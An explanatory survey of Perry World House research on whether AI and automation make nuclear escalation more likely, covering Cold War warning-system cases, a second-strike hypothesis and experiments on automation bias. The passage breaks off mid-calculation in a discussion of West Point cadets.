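# Perry World House research on artificial intelligence, the speed of war and nuclear stability

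## The question, the terms and the historical cases

Perry World House is the University of Pennsylvania's institute for global affairs. It began work in 2016 to apply the university's research to policy, and security is one of its four main subjects. Since 2019, its director, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, and various co-authors have studied whether automation and artificial intelligence make wars, especially nuclear wars, more likely to start or escalate.

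Horowitz was associate director of Perry World House in 2019 and became director soon afterwards. He spent 2022 to 2024 at the Pentagon, where he created an office for policy on emerging military capabilities and then served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. He returned in August 2024 (Perry World House, 2024). He has therefore helped make US policy in the field he studies, which is relevant when he vouches for American caution.

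Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green collected most of the historical cases in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019). Paul Scharre worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Alexander Velez-Green was a defense analyst, also in Washington. Lauren Kahn joined Horowitz for later research on how far people trust algorithms. Horowitz restated the nuclear argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). The papers present their authors' views, not the institute's.

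### Stability and escalation

Most of the argument depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides this capability because it can survive an attack that destroys every base at home. If two rivals both have it, neither gains much by striking first. The result is strategic stability, in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, so war comes only by deliberate choice. Two such states can dispute a border for months without either one launching its missiles out of fear.

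Crisis instability is pressure during a crisis to attack before the other side does. A state with only a few missiles, all in silos the enemy has mapped, might launch them on an ambiguous warning because it could lose them if it waited for a clear one.

The research is mostly about wars that nobody wants, though strategic stability does not rule out deliberate ones. Horowitz and his co-authors distinguish two ways that unwanted wars can start. Accidental escalation is an escalatory act that the state did not intend, such as a missile launch caused by a faulty circuit. Inadvertent escalation is an intended act that crosses an adversary's red line without the state realizing it, as when a navy sinks what it takes for an ordinary submarine but the submarine was carrying the enemy's nuclear missiles. Better engineering can prevent the faulty circuit, but it does much less to prevent the navy's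 mistake, because the weapons worked as they should.

### Rules and learning

Militaries have automated parts of their nuclear forces since the 1960s. A US network that came online in 1968, for example, could carry launch orders to forces in the field even if the command centers were destroyed after a person had started the transmission. Such systems are rule-based, meaning that engineers specify in advance what the machine should do, such as sound an alarm if a sensor reads above a certain level for a certain time. Rule-based automation is reliable where conditions are predictable, as in an airliner's autopilot, but it often performs badly in situations its designers did not foresee.

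A machine-learning program learns its rule from examples instead of having engineers write it. Engineers give it many examples, perhaps images with and without a missile launch, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them correctly. It can pick up patterns that engineers could not have specified, but it can also fail in new ways. An adversary can craft an input that the program misclassifies with high confidence, or tamper with the training examples. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to agree.

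The two papers use the word "AI" differently but do not disagree about what the Cold War systems did. The 2019 paper counts rule-based programs as a "first wave" of AI, while the 2026 article describes the same systems as not involving AI.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The system registered five intercontinental missiles coming from the United States. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov later said that the system had given the warning its highest level of confidence. He put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50 and correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors.

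Petrov relied partly on a gut feeling, but he also had a better reason to doubt the warning. He knew roughly what an American first strike should look like and could compare that with what the screen showed. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Horowitz and his co-authors also criticize the display for reporting a launch when the satellites had measured a flash. If it had reported a flash, the officer would have needed an extra step to interpret the signal, but he would have known that it needed interpretation.

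This incident may not have come as close to war as most accounts suggest. Horowitz (2026) writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs the Soviet procedure and finds several more steps between an alarm and a launch. A validated alarm would have led to a conference call among the political and military leaders, who could then have issued a "preliminary command". This command only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

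Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, interviewed Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, who described a system less willing to wait. He said the aim had been to launch while enemy missiles were still in flight. But even he said that a satellite warning did not count as confirmed until radar had picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. On either account, a warning from Petrov would have had to pass other checks before a launch. The case is strong evidence that a warning system can report a false attack with the highest confidence, but it is weaker evidence that Petrov's judgment alone prevented a war.

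### Why most alarms would be false

There is also a statistical reason to doubt such an alarm. In an invented example, an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack.

Over 100,000 days, which is about 274 years, one should expect a single attack, which the system will almost certainly catch. One should also expect about 100 false alarms. So of roughly 101 alarms, one is real:

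$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0098$$

The probability that this alarm is real is about 1%. An officer who hears that the system catches 99% of attacks might conclude that the alarm is 99% likely to be real, which overstates the probability about a hundredfold. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the probability, but cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 9%.

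The starting odds matter far more. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the same system is right about half the time, and if the chance is 1 in 100, it is right about 91% of the time. An alarm is therefore more credible in a tense week than in a quiet one, but a tense week is also when it would be easiest to act on a false alarm. The starting odds are also an estimate of the adversary's intentions, which satellites cannot measure.

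### VRYAN

The KGB tried to get a similar estimate from a computer. Its program VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack", tracked the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. It was supposed to notify Soviet leaders when only a preemptive nuclear strike could stop the Americans from gaining decisive superiority.

Horowitz and colleagues, relying on a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describe a feedback loop between Soviet leaders' fears and the program's output. By the late 1970s the leaders increasingly suspected that Washington wanted the ability to win a nuclear war. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted this suspicion, and the program's output then confirmed it. The leaders' fears peaked in 1983 during Able Archer, NATO's annual command exercise, when Moscow allegedly raised the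 readiness of some forces in case the exercise was cover for an attack. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest that this made a numerical result more persuasive to them than other kinds of analysis.

It is hard to say how much the computer contributed. When interviewers asked Korobushin what had made an American attack seem imminent in the early 1980s, he listed new US missiles, multiple warheads and flying command posts, but did not mention a computer model. Biased reports on paper could have fed the same loop. The program plausibly added an air of objectivity, because its output looked like a calculation rather than the leaders' own opinion coming back to them.

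### The Patriot shootdowns

Early in the Iraq War, in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, an air and missile defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft. Both times there was a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. The automated radar gave the crews wrong information, and they approved the shots.

Army investigators partly blamed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and give up one's own judgment to it. Experiments in flight simulators had already found this tendency. The investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question" across the Patriot force.

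The Patriot shootdowns did not involve nuclear weapons, but they are probably the case most relevant to nuclear policy, because the usual promise about nuclear weapons is that a human will stay in the loop. The Patriot crews were in the loop. So was Petrov, but his case ended differently because he had grounds for doubt and acted on them. A rule can easily require a person to approve the shot, but whether that person will question what the screen shows depends on training, the time available and what the organization rewards.

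### Perimeter

The Soviet system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", automated part of the launch itself. It was meant to let the Soviet Union retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Accounts differ in detail, but *A Stable Nuclear Future* gives the following version.

1. In a crisis, the military leadership switches the system on. In peacetime it is off.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
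3. If they register one, the system tests whether its communication links to the General Staff still work.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers fire communication rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

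The evidence for the rockets is good. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a test on November 13, 1984, in which a communication rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar range and, in flight, relayed a launch order to a missile in a silo in Kazakhstan. The missile then launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked the test but at first saw nothing unusual in it.

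The sources disagree about the fourth step. Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Korobushin said in 1992 that nobody needed to push a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same research team that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. In Hines and colleagues' record of his account, the trigger "was never realized". The records of both men's statements are summaries from notes, made years after the events. Podvig agrees with Surikov on the main point. Soviet documents show that the leadership discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, that the idea lacked support, and that the command system never operated that way. Most likely, the rockets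 and the backup command post were real, people made the last decision, and the fully automatic version was designed but never built.

The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, although a deterrent can only deter an enemy who knows about it. In an interview published by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson suggested that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet leadership, and Horowitz and his co-authors give a similar explanation. A Soviet leader who learned of incoming missiles might have had ten minutes to decide. He would have to fire at once if he believed the attack would destroy his power to retaliate, but if he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could wait to see whether the radar had detected missiles or a flock of geese.

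The logic is sound, but the evidence that it was the real motive is mixed. Thompson himself gave two other reasons for the secrecy: the Soviet state hid nearly everything, and Americans who knew of the system might have found a way to disable or trick it. The proposal in Podvig's documents called for notifying the adversary once the automatic mode was on, which is ordinary deterrence. Podvig also doubts that Soviet leaders felt much pressure to launch their missiles before they could be destroyed. One document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

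Even if Perimeter calmed Soviet leaders, it could have added a risk of accidental launch. Blair thought that risk impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when the system would be on. In a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organization, Anthony Barrett described a false signal from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to a nuclear war that nobody intended. Horowitz also uses the case to illustrate a broader claim that states unsure of their second strike will accept riskier automation.

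### From cases to rates

These four cases show how automation, or people using it, can fail, but not how often. They were chosen because something went wrong or nearly did, and nobody has a matching list of the times a warning system worked and its operators rightly relied on it. Three of the four come from one country, and Podvig warns that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

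In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate rates directly. Their model uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the smaller failures that must combine to produce a disaster, and the mathematics of events that occur at random. The method requires data on how often real warning systems raise alarms, and they acknowledge in an appendix that public data on this are limited. Data on the detection rate are even scarcer because no country has ever suffered a surprise nuclear missile attack, so a figure like the 99% in the example above could only come from simulation.

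None of the four cases involved machine learning, a point Horowitz makes about the Soviet ones. Their lessons about human behavior probably still apply, since a crew can defer to a trained network as easily as to a radar. The technical lessons may not, because a learning system for launch detection would have to train on simulated attacks, and its mistakes could look nothing like Oko's. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 podcast from Texas National Security Review, Horowitz replies that human watch officers train on the same simulated data, so the question for any new system is what did the job before and how well. Answering it requires comparing the same task with and without the machine, and none of the historical cases provides that comparison.

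## The theory: how machine speed and automation could cause escalation

Since the cases cannot show how often automation fails, Horowitz and his co-authors have used theory to work out which uses of it would be dangerous and which states would accept the danger. Horowitz began with conventional weapons in *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article about autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. These weapons could make military operations faster and reduce human control over battlefield choices, and he asks how both changes would affect arms races, deterrence, crisis instability and escalation during a war.

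### Speed and control

A weapon can be automated without being fast, and speed doesn't require removing human control. A naval mine acts without human control but may wait for months, while a computer that helps a pilot react sooner leaves the pilot in charge. Autonomous weapons usually combine automation and speed, because a remote operator needs time to see, decide and send a command. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017), both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, point out that a weapon that needs no radio link avoids this delay and so has an advantage over a remotely controlled enemy. The end point is machine speed, a pace set by computers that is too fast for people to follow and correct.

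Speed encourages arms races because it mainly helps a state that is faster than its rival. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for tasks too fast for people, such as electronic warfare. But he conceded that competition with a state more willing to delegate might change this. Autonomy is also mostly software, which is easy to copy and hard for a rival to see, so each side has to guess how much autonomy the other has adopted. In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), however, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that militaries were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers and networks, without a fervent arms race.

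Machine speed and automation could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A force that reacts faster is harder to surprise, which should discourage an attack. But Horowitz and colleagues note that an advantage for one side can become a danger when both have it, because leaders on both sides then have little time to decide. A state also cannot show what an autonomous force's software will do as easily as it can parade tanks or test a missile, so an opponent may underestimate the force and take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

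Horowitz worries most about states' fear of losing quickly in a crisis. Sullivan's *NTI Seminar* reports that he told a Nuclear Threat Initiative event in November 2018 that fighting at machine speed could bring faster victory but also faster defeat, and that this fear might lead nuclear-armed states to automate their first strike. He saw a potentially "large" risk from conventional autonomy and "some" risk from automating early warning. Reduced control creates a different problem, because if an autonomous ship fires by mistake during a standoff, its government has to persuade the other side that the attack was an accident. Horowitz (2026) notes that this is difficult when the cause lies in software.

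Once a war has begun, the risk of escalation depends heavily on what the software controls. In his interview with Texas National Security Review, Horowitz distinguished tactical from operational speed. At the tactical level, an autonomous aircraft might carry out a mission faster than a pilot could, but people would still have chosen the mission. He was more worried about a commander letting an algorithm run a whole campaign, matching sensors and weapons to targets, because an accident could then lead to further attacks before anyone had judged what it meant. The two kinds of speed are not fully separate, since many small tactical gains can add up to a faster campaign. An autonomous weapon could also hit a regional command post that relays orders to nuclear forces, and the enemy might take the strike for the start of an attack on its arsenal.

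*When Speed Kills* adds that AI-based weapons create uncertainty because nobody knows the full range of what they might do and their programming is opaque. States may therefore guard against weapons that never work. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government might put its forces on higher alert even if it is wrong to believe that automation threatens its deterrent. Opaque software can also behave in ways its owner does not expect, as when a software fault in 2007 caused eight US F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications as they crossed the international date line.

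But uncertainty can also make leaders careful. If they think automation is unpredictable, they may avoid nuclear brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war to make an opponent back down. Horowitz and colleagues see more danger in leaders who think automation is safer than it is, because they would take risks they didn't understand.

### The second-strike hypothesis

The central hypothesis of *A Stable Nuclear Future* is that states unsure of their second-strike capability will accept riskier automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz applies this to AI, arguing that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to integrate AI in dangerous ways, all else being equal. In the interview, he advised listeners to worry about North Korea rather than the United States.

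A simple decision rule, which the papers do not use, makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose a warning system reports an attack, and leaders believe the report with probability $p$. Let $F$ be the loss from launching if the alarm is false, and $W$ the extra loss from waiting if it is true. Launching at once has the lower expected loss only if

$$pW > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+W}$$

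A state with submarines safely at sea loses little by waiting. If $F$ is 100 and $W$ is 1, its leaders should be more than 99% sure before they launch. A state that could lose its whole arsenal might put $W$ at 100 too, so its leaders would only need to be more than 50% sure. If an alarm had about a 50% chance of being real, the secure state would wait, but the insecure one would be close to launching. Machine speed makes this worse by raising $W$, because leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces within minutes have more to lose by waiting.

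### Early warning and command

Horowitz and colleagues apply the hypothesis to three areas, beginning with the systems that detect an attack and carry orders. Here it predicts that states will differ in which errors they would rather risk. US officials worried most about false alarms. According to research by Lora Saalman that the paper cites, Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack, because they doubted they could detect and counter a sudden strike. But a country that tunes its sensors to avoid missing any attack will usually get more false alarms.

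Machine learning does not remove this difficulty. There are no real first strikes to train a system on, and a state preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to retaliate quickly. Years of correct readings in peacetime would be little evidence of how the system would perform in a crisis, but they could easily persuade leaders to trust it.

Automation could also give leaders more time, which is one of the paper's main arguments for it. In an invented example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the warning system takes 6 minutes to confirm the launch, and an order takes another 6 to reach the forces. That leaves leaders 18 minutes to decide. If software cuts each delay to 1 minute, they have 28.

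But fewer steps mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, probably in part because computers could reportedly restore the targets in about 10 seconds. But Russian missiles would reportedly switch back to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so even an accidental launch could have started a nuclear war.

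In his 2026 article, Horowitz collects the objections to such worries. He asks why a military would fully automate early warning, since militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict. In 2022 the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

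This is a good argument against expecting full automation, but a weaker one against expecting gradual change. Militaries are adding AI to sensors for conventional war, and nuclear command systems rely partly on the same sensors. In the interview, Horowitz called some integration of this kind inevitable. Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. They revisited the argument in June 2026, when militaries were integrating AI into more of their systems, according to CNAS's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

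### Nuclear weapons without crews

An uncrewed bomber could stay in the air much longer than a crewed one. The longest B-2 missions had lasted about 40 hours when Horowitz and colleagues wrote, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80. A state that feared losing its bombers on the ground could keep some in the air throughout a crisis.

Nuclear-armed drones would be harder to control than missiles. A missile normally stays in its silo or on its launcher until someone fires it, but a drone on patrol would carry a nuclear weapon with nobody on board to disable it. In 2011 a US RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained sensitive technology. Cutting a drone's communication links would make it harder to hack but impossible to recall.

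The United States has so far preferred crews. Its new bomber, the B-21, was reportedly going to be "optionally manned", but in 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said the plan was to have a crew and that he liked the man in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions.

Russia has been more willing to do without them. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin confirmed that Russia was developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, for use against aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) lists nuclear-armed underwater drones among the systems Russia is developing to get around missile defenses.

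Russia's motive for building Poseidon fits the hypothesis, since Russian leaders feared that US missile defenses and precision weapons could neutralize their deterrent. But Poseidon is weak evidence of dangerous autonomy, because Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can select its own targets, and part of the danger comes from its slowness. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If Moscow could not recall it, the two governments might be negotiating an end to the war while a nuclear strike was already on its way. Poseidon could also reach only coastal targets, so Horowitz and colleagues expect it to add little to Russia's second strike.

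Horowitz (2026) suggests that uncrewed nuclear platforms might improve stability. A state with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if it always kept some of them at sea or in the air, and it would then have less reason to launch early. He also expects most states to reject such platforms if they would weaken control, though he admits that Russia is a large exception. These two points are in tension because, on his hypothesis, the states that would gain the most security from a nuclear drone are also the most likely to accept an unreliable one.

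### Hidden arsenals and faster wars

Conventional forces could threaten a nuclear arsenal if they could find it. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Satellites and drones could photograph roads, and software could search the images quickly enough to track mobile missile launchers.

Horowitz and his co-authors doubt that this would be enough, because a launcher can move before a strike arrives. After driving at 40 kilometers an hour for 15 minutes, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where a satellite spotted it, an area of about 314 square kilometers. The attacker would have to track every launcher until the weapons arrived, while the defender used decoys and concealment.

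Even a small failure could be disastrous for the attacker. In a hypothetical example, a state has 50 launchers, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The probability of destroying all of them is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. With a 99% chance for each launcher, it rises to about 60%, leaving about a 40% chance that at least one survives to retaliate.

That should deter most attackers, but it is optimistic to assume that the launchers' chances of survival are independent. One system might track all of them, so if it worked against one launcher, it might well work against the rest. The defender would not know how good the system was, and might not be reassured by a 40% chance of keeping a single launcher.

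Submarines are harder to find. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited power, and they struggle to report what they detect because radio works badly underwater. Better software alone would not give them larger batteries. A navy would also have to find, identify, follow and attack every missile submarine at nearly the same time. Narrow passages make the search easier, but Horowitz and colleagues say that only British and Chinese submarines must use them to reach their main targets, and China also has land-based missiles. Horowitz conceded in 2026 that the threat would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed.

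A state might still react to the fear of losing its arsenal, however unlikely the loss. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that fear of being left behind may push states to automate more of their nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing their missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive.

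A fast conventional war could also lead states to adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority to commanders in advance, because leaders might expect to be killed or cut off before they can give an order. Horowitz objects that war plans already allow for conventional defeat and for decisions under stress. A state that loses its army in a week can still retaliate if its submarines survive. This objection applies to states with secure nuclear forces, whereas he worried most about states without them. He also concedes that it is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, because a conventional attack could then put nuclear forces at risk.

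Conventional military uses of AI could also change how much states rely on nuclear weapons. A state that falls far behind might depend on them more, as the United States did in the 1950s to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. But commercial AI and robotics spread quickly, and if they narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries, weaker states may need nuclear weapons less.

### Swarms and flash crashes

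Altmann and Sauer are more pessimistic because they think fighting could start without anyone deciding to fight. In their scenario, two rivals deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other during a severe crisis. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second or risk destruction. If one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other may fire back, and the exchange could spread before anyone can stop it.

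They compare this with programs that already interact in ways their owners did not intend. In 2011 the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, high-speed computer trading helped cause a collapse in US stock prices. Circuit breakers ended the collapse by suspending trading, but no authority could similarly suspend a war between two states.

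The comparison makes runaway escalation plausible but does not show how likely it is. Trading programs are built to respond to one another constantly, whereas a military could keep its swarm at a distance or program it to evade instead of returning fire. Altmann and Sauer expect the demand for speed to weaken such restraint. They also argue that militaries could not test beforehand how opposing swarms would interact, which seems right, since neither side would let the other examine its software.

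Altmann and Sauer think swarms would encourage deliberate attacks too. Swarms could be cheap, spare the attacker's soldiers and overwhelm defenses from many directions, all of which would favor striking first. They could also attack nuclear delivery systems, antennas and sensors. Altmann and Sauer accept that an attacker might have little confidence of disarming a rival this way, but they think even the possibility would make nuclear-armed states more nervous.

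Horowitz agrees that such fears matter even if they are exaggerated. He disagrees with Altmann and Sauer mainly about restraint. In his 2026 article, he gives considerable weight to militaries' desire for control, while Altmann and Sauer expect competition to override that desire and therefore want a ban. Even they limit their claim about escalation to cases in which both sides have autonomous weapons.

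### What would count against the hypothesis

Horowitz describes the link between second-strike confidence and automation as an empirical question. His hypothesis would be weakened if a state with a secure second strike, such as the United States, fielded uncrewed nuclear bombers or let software decide whether to launch. It would also be weakened if insecure states that could build such systems consistently turned them down. North Korean restraint would not be enough evidence, because the country might simply lack the means, and outsiders know very little about its plans.

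China's nuclear buildup could test the hypothesis over time. Schwartz and Horowitz write that its arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If this makes Chinese leaders more confident that they could retaliate, their interest in risky automation should fall, and a rise would be evidence against the hypothesis. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans should control nuclear weapons. This is slight evidence against the hypothesis, since China's earlier fears of a disarming strike should have made automation more attractive, but a promise about control over the weapons need not rule out AI in early warning.

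Any test of the hypothesis has to measure a state's confidence separately from the automation that confidence is supposed to explain. It would be circular to infer from Poseidon that Russia feels insecure and then count Poseidon as evidence for the hypothesis. Perimeter does not clearly support it either, given Podvig's evidence that Soviet planners expected to be able to retaliate.

Regime type is a rival explanation. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may favor automation because they distrust their officers and want a launch to depend on fewer people. Russia and North Korea are autocracies that also have reasons to worry about their deterrents, while the United States is a democracy with a secure one, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of regime type from that of an insecure deterrent. It would be more informative to study a democracy that doubted its ability to retaliate after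 a nuclear strike, or an autocracy that was confident it could.

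## Experiments on how people use AI advice in security decisions

An experiment can compare the same task with and without a machine, which none of the historical cases does. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such a comparison in 1999, and Horowitz and his co-authors build on it. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator in which they followed a moving target, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

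The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). These were errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (about 65%). These were errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's recommendation despite better evidence against it.

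The aid still improved overall performance because it was usually right. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. That would be a good tradeoff if all mistakes were equally serious, but in nuclear early warning a single false alarm could do far more harm than many small improvements would prevent.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can rely too much on a machine even while underestimating its reliability. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics: Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the professional pilots in a related simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

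Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Nothing reduced errors of omission. The results for pairs suggest that adding another person may not make a warning system safer, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have distracted them.

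### National security experts

*Algorithms and Influence* (2022), by Horowitz and MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, reports two survey experiments on how AI changes decisions about using force. US national security experts responded to hypothetical crises between states. They were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

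These findings have opposite implications for escalation. Reluctance to act on AI analysis could prevent an attack based on a false warning, but a harsher response to AI accidents could turn an accident into a war. The experiment suggests that proving an autonomous weapon fired by mistake might not be enough to prevent retaliation, because the experts were readier to retaliate when AI was involved, even though they knew it was an accident. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that practitioners are less forgiving of AI systems than of people who make similar mistakes. The experts may also have been judging the rival's leaders for deploying the weapon, more than the weapon itself.

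The experts' caution about intelligence from AI is harder to assess. It could be algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than a person's, or it could be good sense. Skitka could count her students' mistakes, but a hypothetical crisis has no correct answer to check the experts' choices against. The sample was also entirely American, so it cannot show how Russian or Chinese officials would react to an accident involving an American weapon.

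### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task with right and wrong answers. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

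In most rounds, people then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn randomized all of this, including whether the advice was correct, and gave no advice in some rounds as a control. They mainly measured how often people switched their answer, which happened in 23% of the rounds with advice.

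They predicted that people with no background in AI would distrust it, those with a little would trust it too much, and those with the most would rely on it about as much as it deserves. They measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The prediction is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The results followed the predicted pattern. The table gives the estimated chance of switching after AI advice.

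| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

As knowledge increases, slight aversion gives way to automation bias, which then declines. But switching rates don't fully support these labels, because a person who switches may be correcting a mistake or making one. The most knowledgeable people switched less often than the least knowledgeable, so on this measure alone they look more averse to AI rather than better calibrated.

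It is also hard to say how much respondents should have relied on the advice. Four of the eight kinds of advice were correct and four were wrong, and respondents seem to have received them about equally often. If so, the advice was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. Respondents had no way to know this, and it was reasonable for someone told that an algorithm was "extensively tested" to follow it.

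Better evidence of calibration comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, only about 50% of the switches that followed AI advice improved the answer, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. The latter were apparently better at judging when to follow the advice. However, few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

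Self-confidence mattered too. People who got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred an algorithm to a human when the adviser was still in training.

### Cadets at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who would identify aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by repeating the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Horowitz is the paper's only link to Perry World House, since Kahn was by then at Georgetown University's Center for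 Security and Emerging Technology and Laura Resnick Samotin was at the academy.

The researchers counted mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, about 4% to 12% and 15% to 21%, do not overlap.

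The cadets also paid more attention than the matched public sample to the quality of the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public sample switched almost equally often for both.

Algorithm aversion appeared to be equally common in both groups. The paper counts 44.4% of cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's as rejections of correct advice, and concludes that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But these figures probably overstate aversion. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions provided AI advice, so the public sample should have produced about

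$$702 \times 5 \times \frac{4}{9} = 1{,}560$$

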